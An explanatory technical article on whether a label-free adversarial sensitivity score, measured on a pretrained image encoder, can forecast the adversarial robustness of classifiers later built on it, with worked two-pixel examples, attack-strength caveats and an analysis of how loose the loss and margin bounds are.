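# Predicting the adversarial robustness of a pretrained representation before it is adapted to a task

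## What is being predicted, and why before fine-tuning?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that converts an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers on which others can build classifiers. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly in the way most likely to cause an error. The question is whether, before anyone builds a classifier on an encoder, measuring the encoder alone on unlabeled data can predict how robust that classifier will be. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image encoders.

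### An encoder and its heads

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, into 1,000 classes. They reused it for pictures of six kinds of scene (buildings, forest, glacier, mountain, sea and street). They removed the network's last layer, which served only the original 1,000 classes, and kept the rest, called the encoder. The encoder maps an image x to an embedding g(x), which is a vector of 2,048 numbers in networks of this family.

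They trained a head on top of the embeddings to sort the scenes, which is the downstream task. The head is a single linear layer with one row of weights for each kind of scene. Multiplying row W_j by the embedding gives the score of class j, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The head has only about 12,000 weights, compared with about 66 million in the whole network. The classifier got 91.2% of the test pictures right.

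One encoder can serve many tasks, each with its own head, so any weakness in the encoder is a potential weakness in all of them. *Dithering Defense* (2026), for example, uses a single DINOv2 encoder, a widely used public model, for classification, depth estimation and segmentation (labelling every pixel).

### Small changes, chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier fail. Researchers set a perturbation budget ε and allow the attacker any change whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows larger changes to a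 few pixels or smaller changes to many.

Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A budget of 1/255 allows one level, the smallest step the format can store. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of image encoders, uses 4/255 for L∞ and 2.0 for L2. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and shifting all of them by 4/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length about 6, roughly three times the L2 budget.

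Nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so researchers search for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Each step has the form

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, the classifier's numerical penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each value in the image to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any value that has left the budget back within it. For example, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, train against seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

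PGD can fail to find the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Most papers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under attack within the budget. Because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation, the measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate. On the six kinds of scene, with ε = 1/255, accuracy fell from 91.2% without an attack to 85.3% under attack.

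Such a small fall is unusual. Nern and colleagues had chosen an adversarially trained encoder. Adversarial training repeatedly runs PGD on the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. The method works, but with ten PGD steps per image it takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

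### Three ways to adapt an encoder

The scene classifier came from linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of both the encoder and the head. LP-FT starts with linear probing, then fully fine-tunes the model from the resulting head.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why it helps to train the head before fine-tuning the encoder. Full fine-tuning normally starts with a random head. While the head is still poor, training also changes the encoder's weights to compensate, which shifts the embeddings of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. The head then fits the shifted embeddings and does badly on the rest. Over ten benchmarks, full fine-tuning was 85% accurate on data like the training data and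 59% accurate on data that differed from it, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing, which trains only the head. LP-FT trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole model, so the encoder has less to correct, and its embeddings moved 10 to 100 times less than in full fine-tuning. These experiments tested clean accuracy under a distribution shift and involved no attacker, but they show how much adaptation can change an encoder after it has been measured.

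Other methods fall between these and update only a small part of the network. LoRA, for example, trains a compact correction to some of the weights. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked seven adaptation methods over 231 models and found that robustness also changes during training. On Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs, robust accuracy under several of the methods rose to about 25% after some 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy settled near 90%. A forecast therefore has to name the adaptation method it applies to, since only linear probing leaves the measured encoder unchanged.

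### What a forecast is for

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. Nern and colleagues trained heads for three tasks on the same ImageNet encoder and attacked each with the same budget. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.3% on scenes, from 92% to 16% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and from 87% to 0% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They had to train all three heads and attack the resulting classifiers to find this out.

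The number of training runs needed to choose among encoders grows quickly. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained encoders under two adversarial training objectives and three adaptation schedules, which makes 240 combinations for one task and 1,440 for the study's six tasks. To save effort, it recommends adversarially training only the head and using the result as a proxy for full fine-tuning. This still requires labels and a training run for every encoder and task. A label-free measure would need only unlabelled images and an attack on the encoder.

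A forecast of robustness could also help someone choose which method to try first when adapting an encoder. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, which all used adversarial training during adaptation, the best method depended on whether the encoder was already robust. Linear probing gave the highest robust accuracy on Caltech-256 when the encoder was robust, but stayed below 5% with an ordinary encoder, for which full fine-tuning did best.

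Some users can do little about the encoder and need at least a warning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attackers download a public encoder and use it to craft perturbations that transfer to any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning. Users in this scenario know neither the original training data nor the pretraining method. Repairing the encoder may also be impractical. *Dithering Defense* gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images through a frozen encoder, where adversarially training the encoder would mean retraining the whole system.

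The deeper reason for assessing the encoder first is that adversarial training might be needed only once. Currently, reliable robustness generally requires a new round of adversarial training for every task, according to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). The paper proves that, for a simplified network and synthetic data, a single round during pretraining can be enough, and that ordinary pretraining cannot reach the same robustness however many tasks it includes. Outside such idealised settings, anyone choosing a pretrained encoder needs a way to check how much robustness that round produced.

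### Four targets that can come apart

A prediction of robustness can refer to at least four things. The robust loss gap is the average loss under attack minus the average loss on clean inputs. Robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs classified correctly under attack. A guarantee for one input is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes its predicted class. A ranking orders several encoders by the robustness of the classifiers built on them, without estimating how robust each classifier is.

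An encoder can have a loss gap of zero and still have low robust accuracy. Suppose it maps every image to the same embedding. No attack can change that embedding, so the loss gap is zero and every prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under attack. But the head gives every image the same answer, so its robust accuracy on six equally common kinds of scene is one in six.

Real encoders diverge too. Nern and colleagues also trained heads on an encoder that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked the resulting classifiers with ε = 8/255. They checked whether each test image met a sufficient condition for a guarantee.

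| Head trained for | Robust loss gap | Images that meet the condition for a guarantee | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 13.4% | 42.2% | 70.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 84% |

Fashion-MNIST looks like the more fragile task by the loss gap and the share of guarantees, but its robust accuracy is 14 percentage points higher. The loss gap measures how much a classifier's performance worsens under attack, and the Fashion-MNIST classifier worsens slightly more but starts out much better. Even a perfect forecast of the gap would therefore have led anyone who cares about correct answers to pick the wrong task here.

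A measure can rank encoders correctly even when its accuracy predictions are all off by 30 points, and predictions that are all within 3 points can still put two similar encoders in the wrong order. The correct ranking may also depend on how the encoders are adapted. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven encoders trained without labels with one trained with labels. The label-free encoders generally gave more robust classifiers under linear probing, but fine-tuning narrowed the difference considerably. A claim that a score "predicts robustness" is therefore incomplete without specifying the target, because success at predicting one of these targets is not evidence of success at predicting another.

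### Where the question came from

In 2019 it was unclear whether robustness survives a change of task. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last layers, and retrained those layers on clean images. They then repeated this with progressively more of the network. Robustness held when they replaced only the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they went deeper. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from what the encoder computes.

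Next they froze encoders and trained new heads for other tasks, again on clean images only. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 encoder, a head for CIFAR-10 reached a robust accuracy of 17.70% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary CIFAR-100 encoder. From ImageNet to CIFAR-10, at the smaller budget of 5/255, the robust encoder gave 22.66% and the ordinary one 0.01%. Much of the robustness was lost in transfer, since direct adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 45.84% at 8/255. The loss was smaller when the old and new data were similar. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower with the robust CIFAR-100 encoder, at 72.05% compared with 83.05% for the ordinary one.

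Retraining the whole network could erase the robustness inherited from pretraining. With almost no penalty for moving the embeddings away from their original values, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 89.07% but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. A stronger penalty brought robust accuracy back to between 17% and 19% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

The same experiments show that measuring robustness with a single attack can overstate it. When Shafahi and colleagues put a deeper head with five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet encoder, robust accuracy under PGD appeared to rise from zero to 6.61%. An attack with a different loss function brought it back to 0.00%, so the deeper head had made the classifier harder for PGD to attack but no more robust.

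Around 2020, people concluded that robust encoders tend to give robust classifiers. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that such encoders can also match or beat ordinary ones on new tasks in clean accuracy, which is separate from robustness to attacks. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati later challenged the idea that robustness transfers in *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They fine-tuned networks for 12 tasks and attributed the gains in robustness to higher clean accuracy, with no direct transfer of robustness from the old task. Their explanation may well hold in that setting, but it cannot explain the results of Shafahi and colleagues with frozen encoders, where the classifiers with higher clean accuracy had practically no robustness.

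The early experiments compared robustly trained encoders with ordinarily trained ones, but only after training a head on each encoder and attacking the result. Nern and colleagues proposed measuring the encoder itself with the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score. This score is the largest distance that an attacker within the budget can move an input's embedding, averaged over unlabelled inputs.

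## How is the sensitivity of an embedding measured?

For an encoder g, a set of unlabelled images x_1, ..., x_n and a perturbation budget ε, the AS score is

AS = (1/n) · Σ_i max_{‖δ‖<ε} ‖g(x_i + δ) − g(x_i)‖₂

Here g(x_i) is the embedding of the i-th clean image, and g(x_i + δ) is the embedding of the same image after a perturbation δ. The bars with the subscript 2 give the L2 distance between the two embeddings. The formula takes the largest distance for each image and averages these over the n images. The bars around δ have no subscript because the user chooses that norm. Nern and colleagues mostly use L∞.

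An attack on a classifier's loss needs the correct label, because the loss compares the prediction with it. The AS score compares the encoder's output before and after the perturbation, so it needs no label, head or list of classes. One measurement therefore applies to every task that uses the same kind of images. For example, Nern and colleagues use dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, for four separate tasks, which are predicting a shape's scale, orientation and two position coordinates. Their adversarially trained encoder has the same score, 2.29, for all four.

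### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image x has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder is g(x) = Ax, where the matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The embedding is then (2x₁ + x₂, x₂). With an L∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel can change by at most 0.1, so the allowed perturbations fill a square.

The clean image cancels out, because g(x + δ) − g(x) = Aδ = (2δ₁ + δ₂, δ₂). The length of this vector is a convex function of δ, so it is largest at a corner of the square. The corner (0.1, 0.1) moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.1), a distance of √0.10 = 0.316. The corner (0.1, −0.1) moves it by (0.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.141. The other two corners are the negatives of these and give the same distances. The AS score is therefore 0.316 whichever images we choose. In a real network, which is not linear, the largest distance differs from image to image.

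### Computing the score for a real encoder

Checking corners is hopeless for a real encoder. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the set of allowed perturbations has 2 to the power of 196,608 corners, and the maximum may not even lie at one of them. The practical method is to run PGD on the distance between embeddings. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, write out such an attack. With the L2 distance, it gives the following procedure for the AS score:

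1. Choose the unlabelled images, the norm and the budget, and compute the embedding of each clean image.
2. Add a random offset within the budget to each image.
3. Take a PGD step, using the gradient of the squared embedding distance in place of the loss gradient, and project the result back into the budget and the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, record the distance reached for each image, and average.

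The random offset is necessary because the gradient of the squared embedding distance is zero at the clean image, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) shows that when the image moves a small distance t in a direction v, the squared embedding distance is approximately t² · vᵀJᵀJv, where J is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each number in the embedding changes with each input value. Because this distance grows with the square of t, its gradient is zero at t = 0 and becomes nonzero after any small offset.

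For the two-pixel encoder, gradient ascent can start from the offset (0.02, −0.05) with a step of 0.07. Both components of the gradient are negative, so the first step lowers both coordinates by 0.07 to (−0.05, −0.12), which the projection changes to (−0.05, −0.1). The second step, after projection, reaches the corner (−0.1, −0.1), where the distance is 0.316, the true maximum.

Nern and colleagues ran 20 steps, each with a step size of 0.7 times the budget. They chose these settings because they gave the highest scores across their tasks. This is a sensible criterion because an attack's score cannot exceed the true maximum, so a higher score is closer to it. The procedure also takes fairly little compute. Training or evaluation took between 30 minutes and 3 hours per downstream task on a single consumer graphics card.

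The attack budget ε was 8/255 for the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, the same as in its adversarial pretraining. It was reduced to 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder because enlarging CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST pictures to 256 by 256 pixels creates blocks of constant colour. Each pixel of a 32 by 32 picture becomes a block of 64 pixels, and the attacker can change each of these separately. Presumably, even a small budget can then add fine patterns that no enlarged picture would contain.

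### Why the measured score can be too low

PGD can miss the worst perturbation here too, so the measured score is a lower bound on the embedding's true sensitivity. A weak attack therefore makes an encoder look more robust than it is.

This can happen even with two pixels. From the offset (0.04, −0.06), the same attack moves to the corner (0.1, −0.1). There the second component of the gradient is zero and the first points outside the budget, so the attack stops at a distance of 0.141, less than half the true value of 0.316. One random start in eight ends this way. A single start per image would therefore give an average score of about 0.294, while restarting several times and keeping the largest distance would almost always recover the true value.

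Measurements on real encoders can be far more misleading. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked several encoders with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and varied the number of steps. To put the distances on a common scale, they report the percentage of pairs of clean images whose embeddings are closer together than the distance the attack moved an embedding. A low percentage suggests a stable encoder. The table gives the medians for four encoders, three of which (PixPro, SimCLR and MOCOv2) learned from unlabeled images.

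| Encoder | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained with labels | 98.70% | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| SimCLR | 43.65% | 99.40% | 99.90% |
| PixPro | 14.35% | 85.60% | 99.90% |
| MOCOv2 after adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.00% | 75.35% |

After five attack steps, PixPro looks much safer than the other two ordinary encoders, but after fifty the three are indistinguishable. The adversarially fine-tuned encoder appears perfectly stable after ten steps but is clearly unstable after fifty. The step size explains much of this, because each step moved a value by 0.001, so five steps could cover only a tenth of the budget from the random starting point.

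Raising the budget is a simple way to check whether the search ran long enough. The true maximum cannot fall when the budget grows, because every perturbation that was allowed before is still allowed, so a lower score means the search stopped too early. In the same experiments, PixPro's five-step figure fell from 14.35% to 11.25% when Petrov and Kwiatkowska doubled the budget to 0.10.

A weak attack can underestimate the sensitivity of some encoders more than others, which can change their ranking. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on 42 frozen encoders and compared attacks of 10 and 200 steps within the same L2 budget of 0.25. With ViT-B/16, a standard transformer encoder, 60.1% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly after the 10-step attack, but only 8.4% were after the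 200-step attack. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller encoder trained without labels, the share fell by only 2 percentage points. It fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders, and the 10-step result did not predict which ones (the rank correlation was −0.006, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation).

These attacks used labels and targeted the gap between two class scores, so they did not measure the AS score. But their gradients pass through the same encoders, and I see no reason why attacks on embedding distance would avoid the problem.

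 Longer attacks cost more, however: going from 10 to 200 steps raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

Extra steps do not help when the gradient is uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose the two-pixel encoder first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05. The output is now flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. If it started at the offset (0.02, −0.05) from the clean image (0.5, 0.5), it would record a distance of 0.071. The corner (0.1, 0.1) still moves the embedding by 0.316, so PGD would underestimate the encoder's sensitivity, which rounding has not reduced. Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that masking can fool their attacks and add a probabilistic guarantee that does not rely on gradients.

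### Images, resizing, budget and norm

An AS score depends on both the encoder and the images used to measure it. Nern and colleagues' ImageNet encoder, tested with a budget of 1/255, scored 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on the pictures of scenes, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. A forecast should therefore use a score measured on unlabelled images from the downstream task, because a score measured on the pretraining images could be about 40 times too low.

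Milder changes to the images affect the score less. Nern and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 images and measured the sensitivity of the encoder pretrained on that dataset. The score rose from 0.835 on the original images to 0.949 with the strongest random noise and 1.195 with the strongest zoom blur. The paper also reports a score of 1.0 for what appears to be the same encoder and dataset, so small differences between scores deserve little weight.

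The score also depends on image size. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images for the ImageNet encoder, the score was 15.7 at 256 by 256 pixels, 12.7 at 128 by 128 and 8.2 at 64 by 64. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92% to 86% and then 64%. Even the lowest score is more than six times the encoder's score on ImageNet, so enlargement explains only part of the difference between the datasets. The measurement should use the same image size as the finished classifier.

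The choice of norm can even reverse the order of two encoders. Nern and colleagues measured three versions of their small dSprites encoder with a budget of 16/255 in each norm:

| Encoder | AS score, L∞ | AS score, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2.29 | 0.15 |
| Ordinarily trained | 23.80 | 3.15 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 29.25 | 1.69 |

The untrained encoder is the most sensitive under L∞, but the ordinarily trained one is the most sensitive under L2. The norm may not be the only cause of this difference, because on a dSprites picture the L∞ budget allows perturbations 64 times as long as the L2 budget does. A score can be interpreted only with its norm and budget. It also depends on the scale of the embedding, since doubling every number an encoder outputs doubles its score.

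### Related measures since 2024

Later researchers have used nearly the same maximum to train encoders. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each unlabelled image, it finds the perturbation that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, then adjusts the new encoder's weights to shrink that distance. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so the average loss is then the AS score with each distance squared. *LORE* (2025) builds on this method and reports a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

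Some papers measure distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) uses it because, the paper argues, the L2 distance in high dimensions between a clean image and its attacked version may be almost the same as the distance between images of unrelated classes. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) also attacks the cosine similarity, with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. It first subtracts the average embedding, because some encoders' embeddings cluster far from the origin, where angles distinguish them poorly. Cosine similarity removes the effect of overall scale, but it also misses changes in length that can affect a linear head's output.

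McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, measure sensitivity after a linear readout. They freeze an image encoder, train the readout to predict activity in small regions of the human brain, and search for the image perturbation within the budget that changes the prediction most. Because the readout is trained on brain recordings, this method needs labels and does not measure the encoder alone. Their models predicted brain activity about equally well but differed widely in sensitivity, and those built on adversarially trained encoders were much more stable. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect, so measuring sensitivity requires searching for the largest change.

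An average over directions can understate that worst case. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compute such an average from the Jacobian, without running an attack. For the two-pixel encoder, a small perturbation of length t moves the embedding by a root-mean-square average of 1.73t over all directions, but by 2.29t in the worst direction. Their measure doesn't depend on a search that might stop too early, but it describes only very small changes and would miss the jumps in the rounding example.

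*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compresses the embeddings to three dimensions, then divides their average movement by the typical distance between clean images. It studies 48 small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its attacks take a single step and use labels to raise the classification loss, so the recorded movement may be well below the maximum. Two types of step with the same L∞ budget also had very different effects. Moving every pixel by the full budget lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points, while scaling the gradient so that only the most influential pixel moved that far lowered it by 5.5 points.

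## What does a low score guarantee for a linear classifier?

Nern and colleagues proved two theorems that connect the AS score to a linear head. The first bounds the robust loss gap, and the second gives a condition under which no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction for a given image. Both apply to any network f(x) = W g(x) with an encoder g and a linear head W, regardless of how they were trained. The perturbation can be measured in any norm, as long as the AS score uses the same norm and budget.

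### A limit on the loss

Most classifiers train on a loss called softmax cross-entropy. For this loss, the bound is

robust loss gap ≤ 2 · L(W) · AS + sampling term

Here L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. The sampling term accounts for the difference between the n sampled images and all the images the task could supply. The proof first bounds how much the loss can change when the class scores change, then how much the scores can change when the embedding moves.

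A function is Lipschitz with constant C if changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most C · d. Softmax cross-entropy has this property. If s is the vector of class scores and y is the correct class, the loss is

ℓ(s, y) = ln( Σ_j exp(s_j) ) − s_y

Suppose an attack changes every score by at most t, which is a change of at most t in the L∞ norm. Each exp(s_j) then grows by a factor of at most exp(t), and so does their sum, so the logarithm of the sum rises by at most t. The score s_y falls by at most t. The loss therefore rises by at most 2t, and the constant is 2.

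Nern and colleagues derive the same constant using Jensen's inequality. One line of their proof puts absolute values around an inequality that holds in only one direction, but swapping the two score vectors gives the other direction. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) derives the constant from the gradient, which also shows when it is too pessimistic. If the classifier gives the correct class probability p, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 2(1 − p). The loss therefore increases at nearly the maximum rate of 2 only when the classifier gives the correct class almost no probability, and at p = 0.9 the rate is 0.2.

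The next step concerns the head. The score of class i is W_i · g(x), so a perturbation changes it by W_i · Δ, where Δ = g(x + δ) − g(x) is the movement of the embedding. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

|W_i · Δ| ≤ ‖W_i‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂

No score can therefore change by more than L(W) · ‖Δ‖₂, and the loss on that image can rise by at most 2 · L(W) · ‖Δ‖₂. The perturbation that raises the loss most may differ from the one that moves the embedding furthest, but the proof still holds because the first cannot move the embedding further than the second. The AS score is the average of the largest possible movements, so averaging over the sample gives the bound without its last term.

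The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values is likely to stray from the true mean when all the values lie in a fixed range. Each image's loss gap lies between 0 and C₂, the largest loss that the classifier can incur. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the sample average is then within

C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

of the true mean. For 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05 this is about 0.014 · C₂, and for 100 images it is ten times as much. Cross-entropy has no ceiling of its own, so C₂ depends on how large the scores can get. Hoeffding's inequality also needs a classifier that someone fixed without looking at the sample, so the images should not be the ones that trained the head.

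The bound can be much larger than the actual gap in loss, as the two-pixel encoder shows. Its AS score is 0.316 at a budget of 0.1. With a linear head whose rows are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), L(W) = 0.5 and the bound on the gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.316 = 0.316. The difference between the two class scores is then the second number in the embedding, which is the pixel x₂. For an image of the first class with x₂ = 0.2, an attacker can at most lower x₂ to 0.1. This raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.644, a gap of 0.046, or about a seventh of the bound.

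Most of the excess comes from Cauchy–Schwarz, which allows for an embedding that moves straight along the head's weights. The largest movement, (0.3, 0.1), is mostly in a direction to which this head gives no weight. Using the actual direction would lower the bound from 0.316 to 0.1. The rest comes from using the constant 2 for a classifier whose p is above one half.

### A condition for a single prediction

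Suppose the classifier predicts class y for an image x. The prediction stays the same under a perturbation δ if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, which is the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of class y's lead over j divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. If the condition holds for every δ within the budget, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

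If a perturbation moves the embedding by Δ, it changes class y's lead over class j, f(x)_y − f(x)_j, by (W_y − W_j) · Δ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the size of this change is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂. Class y therefore still scores higher than class j if ‖Δ‖₂ is smaller than the original lead divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖₂. The same argument holds if each class score includes a constant bias, because the biases don't change when the embedding moves.

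*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same quantity geometrically. In the space of embeddings, a flat boundary separates each pair of classes, and the normalised margin is the distance from the embedding to the nearest boundary of the predicted class. The condition therefore holds when a ball around the clean embedding, large enough to contain every position an attacker can reach, touches none of these boundaries.

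For the two-pixel encoder with the same head and image, the weight difference is (0, 1) and the score lead is 0.2. The weight difference has length 1, so the normalised margin is also 0.2. The embedding can move by 0.316, which is more than this margin, so the condition fails. The prediction is still safe, because the attacker can reduce the lead by only 0.1.

An exact test exists for linear encoders, and *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states it for a two-class head. If A is the encoder's matrix and u is the weight difference, the largest change in the lead under an L∞ budget ε is ε · ‖Aᵀu‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Here Aᵀu = (0, 1), so the largest change is exactly ε and the prediction holds for any budget below 0.2. The margin condition can guarantee the prediction only up to a budget of 0.063, because this encoder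 moves the embedding by up to 3.16 times the budget.

With a different head on the same encoder, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit equals the largest possible change. If the weight difference is (3, 1), which points along the encoder's largest movement, then Aᵀu = (6, 4) and the lead can change by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Cauchy–Schwarz gives √10 × 0.316, which is also 1.0. For any encoder and image, some direction of head weights lines up with the largest movement of the embedding, and the limit is exact for a head with weights in that direction. A measurement that has to cover every possible head must allow for this one, so it will overestimate the possible change for most of the heads that people train.

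*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave a guarantee of this type before the AS score was introduced. It divides the predicted class's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can change near the image. The result is exact for linear classifiers and would give the correct budget of 0.2 in the toy example. But the rate depends on the finished classifier, so it can't be computed until the head exists.

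*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) splits that rate into one part for the encoder and one for the head, much as Nern and colleagues do. Its lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation is the normalised margin divided by the encoder's highest rate of change nearby. The split loses the directional information that made the older result exact for linear classifiers, but it allows the same measurement of the encoder to be used for every head.

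The condition also depends on the largest movement for each image, while the AS score is an average. If the average is 0.98, at most half of the images can move by 1.96 or more, but the average does not identify them.

### How tight are the guarantees in practice?

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on the two adversarially trained encoders from the earlier comparisons, with the same budgets. The table gives the calculated loss bound for each of their six heads. It omits the sampling term because the measured gap comes from the same images.

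| Encoder and task | AS score | L(W) | Bound on the loss gap | Measured loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 to scenes | 1.05 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 59.7 | 4.14 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.0 | 213 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet to scenes | 2.75 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.14 |

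The bound holds every time, but it is between 12 and 55 times too high. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. For six kinds of scene, this loss is about 1.8. All six bounds are far above these values, so none of them rules out an attack that makes the classifier worse than guessing.

The CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 encoder has a clean loss of 0.82. To guarantee that its loss under attack stays below 2.3, the bound would have to be below about 1.5, which would require an AS score of 0.17 with the same head. The measured score is 0.98, which is one of the lowest in the study.

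Guaranteeing accuracy would be even harder. A misclassified image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss under attack is below 0.69, some images must still be classified correctly, and a lower loss guarantees more of them. The scene classifier on the ImageNet encoder has a clean loss of 0.25, so the bound on its loss gap would have to be below 0.44 to guarantee any robust accuracy. The bound is 7.7, so it guarantees none, although the classifier gets 85.3% of the images right under attack.

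The bound is loose partly because of the factor of 2. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so the largest distance between the correct class's row of W and any other row can replace 2 · L(W) in the proof. If the rows have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, this lowers the bound by about 30%, which is small compared with a factor of 12 or 55.

Direction probably matters much more. A six-class head compares classes along at most five directions in the ImageNet encoder's 2,048-dimensional embedding space. Movement in the other 2,043 dimensions counts fully towards the AS score but does not affect the predictions. The attack used to measure the score searches for the largest movement in any direction, and its objective does not favour the five that affect the predictions.

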